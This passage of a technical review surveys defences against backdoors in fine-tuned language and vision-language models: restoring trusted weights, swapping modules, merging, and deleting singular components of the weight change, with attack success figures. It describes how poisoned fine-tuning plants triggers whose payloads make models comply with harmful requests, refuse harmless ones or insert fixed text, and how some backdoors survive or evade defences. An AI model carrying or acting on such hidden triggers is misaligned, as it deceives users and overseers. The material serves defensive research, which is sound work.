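# Removing backdoors from neural networks by restoring or projecting their weights

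## Backdoors, weight changes and the two kinds of repair

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. A trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a sentence structure or, for image models, a patch of pixels. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload. In a language model, the payload might be inserting malicious code, refusing harmless requests or ignoring safety rules.

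Some defences edit the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Restoration returns chosen weights to the values they had in a model the defender trusts. Projection removes a few directions, either from the weights themselves or from the change that the suspect training made to them. Both methods are much faster than retraining and can stop a trigger from working. Researchers disagree about how much of the network these edits must change, and about whether the backdoor is gone afterwards.

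### How fine-tuning installs a backdoor

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses it to build a harmless backdoor. The model is trained on questions about capital cities, and many of the questions include a user's wrong guess, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito. Most of the training examples teach the model to give the correct answer anyway, in this case Lima. In 12.5% of the examples, Khilar puts a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the guess. This agreement is the backdoor's payload. After training, the model answers Quito when the trigger comes before the question and Lima when it doesn't.

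Training produces this split because it adjusts the weights to lower a loss summed over clean and poisoned examples. The loss is high when the model gives the target answers a low probability, so a model that always gave the right capital would score badly on the poisoned examples, and one that always agreed would score badly on the clean ones. To score well on both, the model has to make its answer depend on the phrase. Khilar also trains on decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share part of the trigger but are paired with the honest answer, so the model cannot respond to just any odd prefix.

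The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs it answers correctly. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts. A working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy at about 0.88, where it was without the poison. ASR depends on which inputs count as triggered. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) report an ASR of 100% for one small model on the exact phrase it was trained with, but 60.4% when averaged over 20 different suffixes.

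### The parts of a transformer that the repairs touch

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write one layer's contribution to it as

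h(new) = h(old) + W_attn·z_attn + W_mlp·z_mlp

Here h is the token's vector, and the two z vectors are what the attention part and the MLP compute internally. W_attn and W_mlp are the output matrices, which researchers say "write to" the residual stream. The query, key and value matrices of attention and the input matrices of the MLP "read from" it. A repair can therefore act where the network picks up the trigger or where it produces the payload.

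Image models of this type have the same structure but use patches of the picture as tokens. Models that take both images and text usually connect an image encoder to a language model through a small module, and in several of the experiments the backdoor is in that module alone.

Many people fine-tune a model without changing its original weight matrices. *LoRA* (2021) freezes a weight matrix W0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product acts as an addition to W0. An 896-by-896 W0 holds 802,816 numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 14,336, because B has only 8 columns and A has only 8 rows. People share these adapters as separate files, which is also convenient for attackers. The poisoned adapters that Fu and Gao study change less than 0.88% of a model's parameters.

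### The weight change, and restoration

Let W be a weight matrix in the suspect model and W0 the same matrix in the base model, the trusted model from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect. The weight change is

ΔW = W − W0

For any activation vector a that enters the matrix, the two models' outputs differ by Wa − W0a = ΔW·a, the identity from which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start. The useful task and the backdoor are both in ΔW, without labels. For a LoRA adapter ΔW is simply BA times a fixed scaling factor. (Khilar's trigger search subtracts a separate clean fine-tune instead of the base model, so its differences are not ΔW in this sense.)

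Restoration sets ΔW to zero on a chosen set of weights. With a mask m that holds a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to put back, the repaired matrix is

W′ = W0 + m ⊙ ΔW

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used an equivalent formula on BERT, an early language model. They chose the weights to restore at random and then fine-tuned the mixture on a small clean dataset. Because a trigger word can leave its mark in the embedding table, they also reset the embeddings of the 200 words whose vectors had moved furthest relative to how common the words are.

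If the mask is zero everywhere, restoration returns the base model, which removes the backdoor along with everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. Fu and Gao did the equivalent for their adapters by setting B to zero, and ASR fell to 0% on all the poisoned models. It is harder to remove the backdoor by restoring only some of the weights. Khilar restored all the weights that the trigger search had scanned, a set of early-layer matrices in which the trigger was plainly readable, but ASR stayed at 97%. Weights can therefore carry a trace of the trigger without being the ones that make it work.

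### Splitting a weight change into components

Restoration treats a matrix as a grid of separate numbers. The alternative treats it as a map from input directions to output directions, and the standard tool for that is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix as a sum

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term is a singular component. The component responds to whatever part of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and sends the result out along uᵢ. All the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values run from largest to smallest.

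For example, a weight change with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. The first component has both rows equal to (1.5, 1.5) and responds to inputs along (1, 1). The second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and responds to inputs along (1, −1). The squared norm of a matrix, the sum of its squared entries, equals the sum of its squared singular values, here 9 + 1 = 10, so deleting the first component removes 90% of it.

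The deletion need not remove 90% of any behaviour. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations along (1, −1). The first component does not respond to that direction, so deleting it leaves the matrix's response to the trigger unchanged. If the trigger shifts them along (1, 1) instead, the whole response disappears. Later layers are nonlinear, so a modest cut in one matrix can also cause a large change in the output. Fu and Gao shrank the norm of their adapters' B matrices by 19.02%, along directions chosen for their response to trigger-like suffixes, and the attack success rate fell from 60.4% to zero.

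The size of ΔW can also be misleading. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that reordering the hidden units of an MLP, together with the matrices that read and write them, doesn't change what the network computes. The reordering makes ΔW large in every direction, which can hide a small change from fine-tuning.

Papers use the SVD in ways that are easy to confuse, because "low-rank approximation" can describe opposite edits:

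| Edit | Resulting matrix | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate W | the k largest components of W | mostly the base model's strongest structure, whatever fine-tuning added |
| Keep the large part of ΔW | W0 + the k largest components of ΔW | the base model plus the biggest changes |
| Delete the large part of ΔW | W − the k largest components of ΔW | the suspect model minus the biggest changes |

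Truncating W is a poor way to look for a backdoor, because ΔW is usually much smaller than W0. In one of Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changes the scanned matrices by about 0.1% of their norm or less. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a monitor that uses singular directions to flag suspicious inputs. When they took the directions from W instead of ΔW, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

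The other two edits are deleting components of ΔW, which tests whether the backdoor needs them, and keeping only those components, which tests whether they suffice. *ProjLens* (2026) reports both tests for backdoors in the connecting module of an image-and-text model. Removing the largest components mitigated the backdoor, and adding only those components to clean weights raised ASR from 0% to 89.1%. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified the few directions in ΔW that a clean fine-tune does not share. Deleting these reduced ASR to nearly zero, but keeping them alone gave only a low ASR, so they were necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient. Yang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor depends on the ordinary task directions around it.

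A defender can also select components of ΔW by criteria other than size. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that scores each component against an estimated backdoor pattern and shrinks the singular values of the components that score high. At its extreme setting, the method deletes those components entirely.

### Projection

Projection deletes everything that a matrix writes to, or reads from, a chosen set of directions. Put the output directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, into the columns of a matrix U. The edited matrix is

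W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. UUᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and subtracting it leaves the rest. For a single direction r the formula becomes W − rrᵀW, which Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, apply to the embedding layer and to every attention and MLP output matrix.

One could instead leave the weights alone and project the layer's output each time the model runs. For a linear layer the two are the same operation. If the layer computes Wx + b, where b is a fixed bias vector, then

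(I − UUᵀ)(Wx + b) = [(I − UUᵀ)W]x + (I − UUᵀ)b

so the defender can do the subtraction once, to the weights and the bias, and store the result. Many language models have no bias in these layers, and then the second term drops out. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) extends the argument to the whole residual stream: if every matrix that writes to the stream, and every output bias, has lost a direction, nothing in the network can put that direction there. The guarantee needs all of them. An unedited layer further up can write the direction back.

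The same idea works on the input side, as W(I − VVᵀ), with V holding the directions that the matrix should no longer read. It also matters whether the defender projects W or only ΔW. Projecting W deletes what the base model itself did along those directions, useful or not. Yang and colleagues project only the change. With their chosen input directions in the columns of D, the repaired matrix is

W′ = W − ΔW·DDᵀ

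Multiplying by D gives W′D = W0D, so the repaired matrix acts exactly like the base model's matrix along the chosen directions. Along all directions orthogonal to them, it still acts like the suspect model's matrix. This edit is restoration in a rotated set of coordinates. Deleting singular components of ΔW is the special case in which the columns of D are some of the v's, and restoring the whole matrix is the case in which D covers every direction. For a LoRA adapter, Fu and Gao project only B, and once U spans all of B's columns, only the base model remains.

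### What the defender has to work with

The defender usually has the suspect model's weights, a trusted base model and perhaps a little clean data, but does not have the poisoned examples or know the trigger. Yang and colleagues assume this. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who downloads a fine-tuned BERT from a stranger, can get the original from its official source, and lacks the data or computing power to redo the fine-tuning. In Fu and Gao's setting, the clean data consists of 12 instructions.

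Some work makes different assumptions, which affect how its results should be read. Kim and colleagues need no base model, but they assume that the defender already knows the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the trigger, and say that they are studying a mechanism rather than offering a defence. The other methods depend most on the base model being clean. If an attacker poisoned the base model before its release, the backdoor is in W0 and ΔW contains none of it, so restoration puts the backdoor back.

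Researchers who share this starting point disagree about the best repair. Some favour restoring as much of the base model's weights as possible without losing the useful task, because the base model never had the backdoor. Others argue that a backdoor installed by fine-tuning occupies a few identifiable directions, and that removing those does less damage to the useful task than restoring whole layers.

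Fu and Gao doubt that either kind of partial edit removes the backdoor. They distinguish suppression, in which the trigger no longer works but the weights still make the backdoor easier to relearn or recover, from erasure, in which the repaired model is no closer to the backdoor than a model that never had it. ASR can be zero in both cases, so they also use a relearning test, which briefly trains the repaired model on a few poisoned examples to see how fast the backdoor returns. They make this argument in a 2026 preprint, and ran most of the decisive controls on a single model with half a billion parameters.

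## The case for putting trusted weights back

If the base model is clean, everything the attacker installed lies in ΔW, the change from the base weights. Setting ΔW to zero in every matrix must therefore remove it, as it did for Fu and Gao's LoRA adapters. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the payload, how many backdoors there are or how the attacker trained them. Methods that search for the backdoor lack this guarantee because they can miss something.

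Restoring all the trusted weights also removes everything useful that the fine-tuning taught, and a defender with little data can't easily teach it again. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT correctly classifies 92.32% of the film-review sentences in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, after fine-tuning on the full training set, but only 76.10% after fine-tuning on 64 sentences. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy falls from 91.56% to 49.95%, which is no better than guessing. The poisoned models in their experiments scored about 90% or more on both tasks, so a defender with 64 clean examples has good reason to keep part of ΔW.

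Partial restoration assumes that putting weights back will remove the backdoor before it ruins performance on the useful task. As the share of restored weights rises from 0% to 100%, attack success rate (ASR) and task accuracy both fall towards the base model's levels. If ASR drops sharply while accuracy is still high, the defender can stop there. Most of the research is about which weights to restore first.

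### Restoring weights at random, then retraining

Fine-mixing (2022) chooses at random which weights to restore. In the example that Zhang and colleagues plotted, a trigger word in SST-2, keeping about 20% of the suspect weights worked best, so the method restored the other 80% or so to their trusted values.

With about 30% of the suspect weights kept, mixing stopped the trigger but badly damaged accuracy. The second step, fine-tuning on 64 clean sentences, recovered most of the loss. The mixture is a good starting point for fine-tuning because it holds some of the suspect model's knowledge of the task, and the rest of its weights have the pretrained values that made BERT easy to fine-tune originally. Fine-tuning the unmixed model on the same 64 sentences left its ASR at 100%. Clean sentences don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the weights that respond to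 it.

The defender also has to choose how many weights to restore without being able to measure the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum accuracy, 89% for SST-2, and raised the share of weights kept from the backdoored model from zero until the repaired model passed that minimum. This restores as many weights as the minimum accuracy allows and needs only clean data.

Across seven attacks on each of three sentiment datasets, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 16.64% on SST-2, 17.92% on IMDB and 12.03% on Amazon reviews, while accuracy fell by about two points. Some of the remaining ASR is ordinary error, since a clean classifier also puts some reviews in the attacker's target class by mistake. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR of 8.5% for a never-poisoned BERT on SST-2 with rare-word triggers. Some attacks remained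 much more effective than the averages suggest. One trigger-word attack on IMDB still worked 66.19% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that keeping a random selection of the fine-tuned weights worked better than keeping those that fine-tuning had changed most. On SST-2, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 16.64% with random selection and 25.42% with the selective version. They suggest that the selective version is harder to tune, because it worked only when the kept share was between 1% and 5%, compared with 5% to 30% for random selection. The selective version is also easier to attack. An attacker who limited the change in the trigger word's embedding got an ASR of 59.46% against it and 21.85% against the random version.

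Embeddings need separate treatment because a small clean dataset probably never contains the trigger word, so fine-tuning leaves its vector alone. E-PUR (embedding purification), the step that resets 200 word embeddings, picks the words with the highest scores. The score of word i is

‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(fᵢ, 20))

where δᵢ is the change in the word's embedding and fᵢ is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. In normal fine-tuning, the size of the change grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger is rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data, so its embedding moves too far for its frequency. In one model the trigger scored 0.4353, while every other word scored below 0.1. Against an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 44.63% without this step and 14.25% with it.

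Fine-mixing reduced the ASR of an attack triggered by sentence structure from 97.52% to 22.07%, even though resetting the embeddings of a few words should do little against such a trigger. Three defences that look for suspicious words in the input left the ASR above 93%.

The method did much worse on tasks that compare two sentences. Even though Zhang and colleagues accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy on these tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) with a trigger sentence was still 88.71% on a question-matching task and 86.02% on QNLI. Using 512 clean examples instead of 64 lowered it to 37.75% and 21.85%. In these hard cases, the attacker had trained BERT on the task and the backdoor together. When the attacker instead added the backdoor to a model already trained on the task, 64 examples reduced ASR to 42.66% and 31.40%. Zhang and colleagues also plotted accuracy and ASR over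 the space of weights. In an easy case, they found a region between the pretrained and backdoored weights with high accuracy and low ASR. In a hard case, ASR stayed above 70% whatever share of the backdoored weights they kept.

### Replacing whole modules

Tong and colleagues use a method called guided module substitution, which replaces whole matrices without retraining afterwards. It can replace any of the six matrices in each transformer layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, and the input and output matrices of the MLP. The replacements come not from the base model but from a donor model with the same architecture, fine-tuned on a similar task. For a suspect model trained on SST-2, they used a donor trained on IMDB reviews. This donor scores 89.1% on SST-2, so even replacing every matrix lowers the score by only about seven points.

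The search starts with the donor's weights in every module of every layer, so the backdoor is absent. At each step, the method tries putting the suspect weights back into one type of module across the selected layers, or into one whole layer, and keeps the change with the best score. The score weighs the fall in ASR against the fall in accuracy, so the method restores suspect weights only where they seem necessary for the task. On a 24-layer model, the search takes four minutes on one GPU.

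Estimating ASR without knowing the trigger requires some data. Tong and colleagues assume the defender trained the model on untrusted examples and still has at least a small part of them. The defender uses a random sample as clean data and the examples on which the suspect model is most confident as poisoned data, because backdoored models are often unusually confident on triggered inputs. On SST-2, the repair still worked when 90% of the supposedly clean sample was poisoned, but on AG News, a news-topic dataset, it failed at 80%. The repair also worked with only clean data, leaving an ASR of 4.7%, but accuracy was 88.3% instead of 91.6%.

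The next table gives the ASR for RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, with the figures for a never-poisoned model beside it.

| Attack | Trigger | SST-2: before | after | never poisoned | AG News: before | after | never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | rare words | 100.0% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 99.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| InsertSent | a fixed sentence | 100.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 99.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
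| LWS | chosen synonyms | 98.0% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 99.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| HiddenKiller | sentence structure | 96.5% | 10.4% | 16.5% | 100.0% | 6.5% | 1.1% |

The repair lowered accuracy by three to five points on both datasets. The comparison with a never-poisoned model matters most on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, where HiddenKiller's ASR was 64.2% after repair and 53.6% on the never-poisoned model. HiddenKiller rewrites tweets in formal sentence structures, and even a clean classifier often misclassifies the results.

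The choice of modules seems to depend more on the task than on the trigger. Tong and colleagues applied the pattern of replacements found for BadNets on SST-2 to the models with the other triggers, without a new search. ASR was 9.8% for InsertSent, 22.3% for LWS and 13.2% for HiddenKiller, so someone without the training data could reuse a known pattern with some loss of effectiveness. The method also worked on the LoRA adapters of three language models with about 7 billion parameters each, where swapping modules left ASR between 3.5% and 16.4%. Those models were only classifying the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, so the result is only weak evidence about backdoors in open-ended text.

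Tong and colleagues argue that replacing a module is safer than adjusting it, because nothing of the suspect module remains. In a small relearning test with 0.1% of the original poisoned data, the attack success rate (ASR) of the model repaired by replacement rose from 3.83% to 11.93%, close to the 9.50% that a never-poisoned model reached. The ASR of a model repaired by averaging rose from 84.40% to 98.19%.

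### Restoring a share of the channels

The output channel is a finer unit. It consists of one row of a weight matrix and its bias, and it produces one number in the layer's output. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restores channels in the module that connects an image encoder to a language model. In the experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only this connector, so ΔW is zero everywhere else.

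Their selection rule comes from an observation about clean images. Small worst-case changes to a backdoored connector raise its loss more than changes of the same size to a clean connector. To find the channels responsible, the method multiplies each channel's output uᵢ by two extra numbers:

ũᵢ = uᵢ · θᵢ(1 + δᵢ)

Here θᵢ starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1, and δᵢ is a disturbance of at most 0.016 in either direction. The method first finds the disturbances that raise the loss most on 256 clean examples, then adjusts the θ's to lower the loss under those disturbances. A penalty pushes every θ towards zero, while the clean loss without disturbances keeps θ higher for the channels that the task needs. After 1,000 rounds, the channels with the lowest θ are the most suspicious. The method then discards θ and δ and restores the 30% of channels in each layer that had the lowest θ to their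 pretrained values.

Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on image captioning and on questions about images, using six attacks for each model and task. After the repair, the attack success rate was at most 1.70% in all 24 settings. It was at most 2.94% when the attacker knew the method and simulated the repair during the poisoned training. Every attack's payload was the same fixed sentence, which is easier to recognise than a subtle change in behaviour.

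Restoring randomly chosen channels also weakens the backdoors. When Liu and colleagues restored the same number of channels at random, ASR in LLaVA's captions fell from above 92% to between 0.66% and 34.08%, depending on the attack. Random restoration was less effective on Qwen3-VL, where it left ASR between 16.40% and 67.82%. Restoring the rows with the largest norms left ASR below 2% for four of the six attacks on LLaVA's captions, and the captions were slightly better than with the learned scores. The learned scores are worth using mainly on Qwen3-VL, whose connector has several parts. Both groups of layers in that connector also needed repair, since restoring channels in only one of them left ASR between 31.30% and 97.52%.

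The same study shows most clearly how much caption quality falls as more of the model's weights are restored. It scores captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with captions that people wrote for the same image. The ranges below cover four attacks on Qwen3-VL.

| Treatment of the connector's channels | ASR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.70–99.32% | 121.71–128.38 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% to pretrained values | 0.04–1.70% | 123.03–126.09 |
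| The same 30% to zero | 0.00% | 97.37–118.28 |
| All to pretrained values | 0.00% | 68.84 |

Raising the share from 30% to 100% lowers ASR by less than two points and reduces the caption score by about 45%. Between 10% and 50%, ASR and caption quality both decline gradually as the share rises. A defender who has to be certain would go to 100% and accept the loss in caption quality, while many others would stop near 30%. They wouldn't know the ASR when they stopped, though, because measuring it requires the trigger. Liu and colleagues recommend 30% as a fixed setting.

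Zeroing the selected channels stops the trigger slightly better than restoring them, but it makes the captions worse. A zeroed row loses the base model's useful contribution, W0, as well as ΔW. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with BERT. Fine-pruning, an older defence that sets weights to zero before the clean fine-tuning, could remove backdoors if it zeroed more than about 80% of the weights, but within the accuracy limit on SST-2 it left ASR at 100%. With pretrained values, the defender can remove much more of the suspect model for the same loss of performance.

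Restoration doesn't repair the damage an attack does to the model's performance on its normal task. Before restoration, the VLOOD attack on LLaVA had already reduced accuracy on image questions to 41.60%, compared with about 74% under the other attacks. Channel restoration lowered VLOOD's success rate to 1.40%, but accuracy fell further, to 26.57%.

### Diluting the weight change with other models

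Model merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed it as a defence, mainly by averaging the suspect model with others from public collections. For N models fine-tuned from the same base, the average is

W̄ = W0 + (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_N) / N

so each model's change shrinks to 1/N of its size. The other models may have backdoors too, provided that these are different. If they all do the same task, their useful changes support one another while each backdoor is alone.

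Averaging a backdoored model with others does not necessarily weaken the backdoor in proportion to that model's share of the average. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of averaging on an attack designed to work inside merged models. ASR was 91.67% with two models, 87.5% with three, 16.67% with four, 4.17% with five and zero with six. The backdoor still worked when the backdoored model made up a third of the average, but mostly failed at a quarter. Averaging with only one or two other models may therefore achieve very little. Tong and colleagues found the same with a single donor on SST-2, where averaging left ASR between 56.2% and 84.4%.

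*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) builds a new model by taking some modules from one suspect model and some from another. The paper justifies this with a two-layer linear network. Let a be the output difference due to the two models' first layers, and b the difference due to their second layers. A model that averages the two parents' weights is ‖a + b‖/2 from each parent. A switched model, with one layer from each, is ‖b‖ from one parent and ‖a‖ from the other. Since ‖a + b‖ cannot exceed ‖a‖ + ‖b‖, the switched model's total distance from its parents is at least as large as the averaged model's. This explains why switching might break a backdoor that averaging only weakens, but the proof ignores the product of the two layers' changes, and distance from a poisoned parent does not guarantee a low ASR.

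For deep networks, Li and colleagues search for a pattern in which connected modules rarely come from the same model. They then use 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the candidates. With two poisoned RoBERTa-large models that had different word-based triggers, the average attack success rate was 40.4% after switching modules and 62.2% after averaging weights. When one of the two models was clean, the rates fell to 12.2% and 39.3%. Switching can therefore work without trusted weights, but it works much better with them.

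*Lethe* goes back to a trusted base and makes its own clean partner. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, fine-tune the base model on less than 10% of the clean training data with LoRA, then merge it with the suspect model. They use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights. For models this similar the arc is nearly a straight line, so the merged model is close to

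W0 + t·ΔW_clean + (1 − t)·ΔW

where t is the share given to the clean model. This shrinks every part of the suspect change by the same factor and adds some clean learning to make up for the loss. In the classification tests on three models, ASR was at most 6.6%, often down from nearly 100%. The method also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, however, so these scores are not for merging alone. It wasn't always the best repair either. Against one attack on Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning gave zero ASR and 90.1% accuracy on SST-2, while *Lethe* gave 1.3% and 70.6%.

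### A clean base, an available copy and separable learning

The guarantee for full restoration holds only if the base model is clean, and a base model can be compromised in several ways. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses a language model, GAPERON, that acquired language-switching backdoors during pretraining. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a compromised model that kept an attack success rate of about 40% after fine-tuning on unrelated news articles. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model with a clean start, so normal testing would not have exposed the backdoor. Restoring this model to its starting point would make the backdoor stronger, because fine-tuning had weakened it.

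Testing the base model for backdoors may miss one that is dormant. In the attack described in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker trains a backdoor into an image encoder and suppresses it before release, and later fine-tuning activates it. Fully restoring the encoder's weights would make the backdoor dormant again, but a method that restores weights and then fine-tunes on clean data, as Fine-mixing does, could reactivate it. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) also cites evidence that pretrained models have inherent triggers, patterns that act like a backdoor although nobody planted them, and restoration doesn't remove these.

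A donor can have a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't share the suspect model's. Tong and colleagues repaired a model with a BadNets backdoor using a donor that had a HiddenKiller backdoor, and ASR fell to 4.5%. A BadNets donor with different trigger words also worked, but when the donor had the same trigger words as the suspect model, ASR stayed at 100%. Two unrelated downloads are unlikely to share a backdoor, but this is more likely if both models were trained on the same poisoned dataset.

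Trusted weights are often easy to get for open models. BERT's publisher still distributes the original, and Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT-base models fine-tuned on SST-2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The weights must match the suspect model's architecture so that each matrix has a counterpart. Tong and colleagues leave the use of weights from a different architecture to future work. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model, or who doesn't know which base it came from, can't use restoration.

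Separability is the weakest of the three assumptions, because nobody can check it beforehand. The experiments on sentiment and image captions suggest that the model often loses the backdoor before it loses the task, but Fine-mixing's failures on sentence pairs show that this isn't always true, particularly when the model learned the task and the backdoor together and the defender has few clean examples. The backdoor can also overlap with skills that the defender isn't measuring. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction in their language models correlates with the directions that control refusal, so deleting it made the models less safe. Restoring whole channels or modules is less precise than deleting one direction, and most of the restoration studies measured only ASR and performance on the fine-tuned task.

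## The case for deleting singular components of the weight change

Restoration resets whole rows, matrices or layers, so it discards any useful learning in them along with the backdoor. If the backdoor takes up only a few singular components of ΔW, a defender could subtract those from W and keep the rest of the fine-tuning, though it is difficult to know which components to subtract.

### Why a backdoor might fit into a few components

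A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload only has to recognise one pattern and shift the output in one direction. In a linear layer, one singular component can do this. The useful task usually needs different responses to many different inputs, and therefore more components.

Training also tends to produce a component of this kind. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is the product g·aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output. Poisoned examples contain the same trigger, so their a's have a part in common, and they have the same target, so their g's do too. Over many training steps, the common parts add up to a rank-one component, while the parts that vary between examples partly cancel. A few dozen poisoned examples can therefore produce a distinct component even when mixed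 with a thousand clean ones. The argument is weaker for triggers such as a writing style, which produce more varied activations. It also covers only one matrix at a time, and a transformer has hundreds.

### Singular vectors and learned behaviours

Zhong and Raghunathan provide evidence that the leading singular vectors of ΔW correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. They build on a finding by Jain and colleagues (2024) that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along these vectors. In each layer, they decompose ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream and keep the output directions of the 20 largest components of each. They then measure how closely the model's activations align with each direction on ordinary chat traffic and record the range. Their monitor flags a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the range for any direction.

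In tests on nine kinds of backdoored language model, whose triggers make them comply with harmful requests, the monitor flagged every triggered completion for six kinds and 99.81%, 93.33% and 66.67% for the other three. It wrongly flagged at most 0.70% of ordinary traffic. The trigger words in the 66.67% case included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats and probably widened the range the monitor treated as normal. A repeat with different trigger words gave a much better result.

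Direction seems to matter more than the total size of the change. On five models poisoned during training on human preferences, the monitor flagged between 98.72% and 100% of the triggered prompts. A baseline that measured only how far the activations had moved from the base model's caught between 11.50% and 97.44%.

A behaviour can also have its own directions even if it is rare in the training data. In the chat model OLMo, Zhong and Raghunathan found three directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, a topic that made up only 0.10% to 0.13% of the training examples they sampled. Poisoned examples are similarly rare and specific.

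Detecting a behaviour along a direction doesn't prove that deleting the direction would stop it. Khilar could read the trigger in a set of early-layer matrices, but restoring them left the backdoor working. Zhong and Raghunathan changed activations along their directions while a model ran, but did not edit ΔW itself. They tested this mainly on models that developers had fine-tuned to suppress certain knowledge. In one model, it recovered 76.92% of the original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 38.61% on a similar test of cyberattacks. A model trained to forget Harry Potter resisted the same treatment. Some fine-tuned behaviours therefore depend on the leading directions much more than others do.

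### Removing and recovering backdoors in an image-and-text model

*ProjLens* tests deletion directly, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the connector, which here consists of two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. About one poisoned example accompanies every ten clean ones. There are four backdoors:

- Noise over the whole image makes the model refuse to answer.
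- A green patch adds a fixed sentence to the caption.
- A prohibition sign makes the model describe a pink elephant flying in the sky.
- An oil-painting style makes it comply with harmful requests.

The paper subtracts the connector's weights before the poisoned fine-tuning from its weights afterward. The difference is therefore ΔW as defined earlier, and it contains the useful task as well as the backdoor. The removal test deletes the k largest components of this difference from the poisoned weights, and the recovery test adds them to the clean weights.

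The next table shows what happened when *ProjLens* removed components from one matrix at a time. The scores measure task performance rather than ASR. They appear to be for triggered images, because the unedited refusal model scores 6.01% here but 66.67% on clean images. CIDEr scores are on a scale 100 times smaller than in Liu and colleagues' results.

| Backdoor and score | Matrix | Nothing removed | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Clean images, nothing removed |
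|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, accuracy | W₁ | 6.01% | 20.77% | 70.49% | 62.30% | 60.66% | 61.75% | 66.67% |
| | W₂ | 6.01% | 65.57% | 70.49% | 61.75% | 61.20% | 61.75% | |
| Added sentence, CIDEr | W₁ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| | W₂ | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | |
| False caption, CIDEr | W₁ | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
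| | W₂ | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | |
| Harmful requests, share of harmless replies | W₁ | 28.91% | 86.91% | 81.05% | 78.91% | 77.93% | 75.98% | 99.22% |
| | W₂ | 29.91% | 37.89% | 52.15% | 53.32% | 51.56% | 52.15% | |

On the refusal backdoor, deleting one component of W₂, or two of W₁, brought accuracy back to about its level on clean images. The percentages are consistent with a test of 183 questions, so a difference of a few points between columns amounts to a handful of answers.

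The results for the two captioning backdoors are much weaker. For the added-sentence backdoor, deleting components from W₁ barely changed the score, while deleting them from W₂ lowered it. For the false-caption backdoor, the best score was less than half of the clean score. Without ASR figures, we can't tell whether the trigger still worked or the deletion had damaged captioning.

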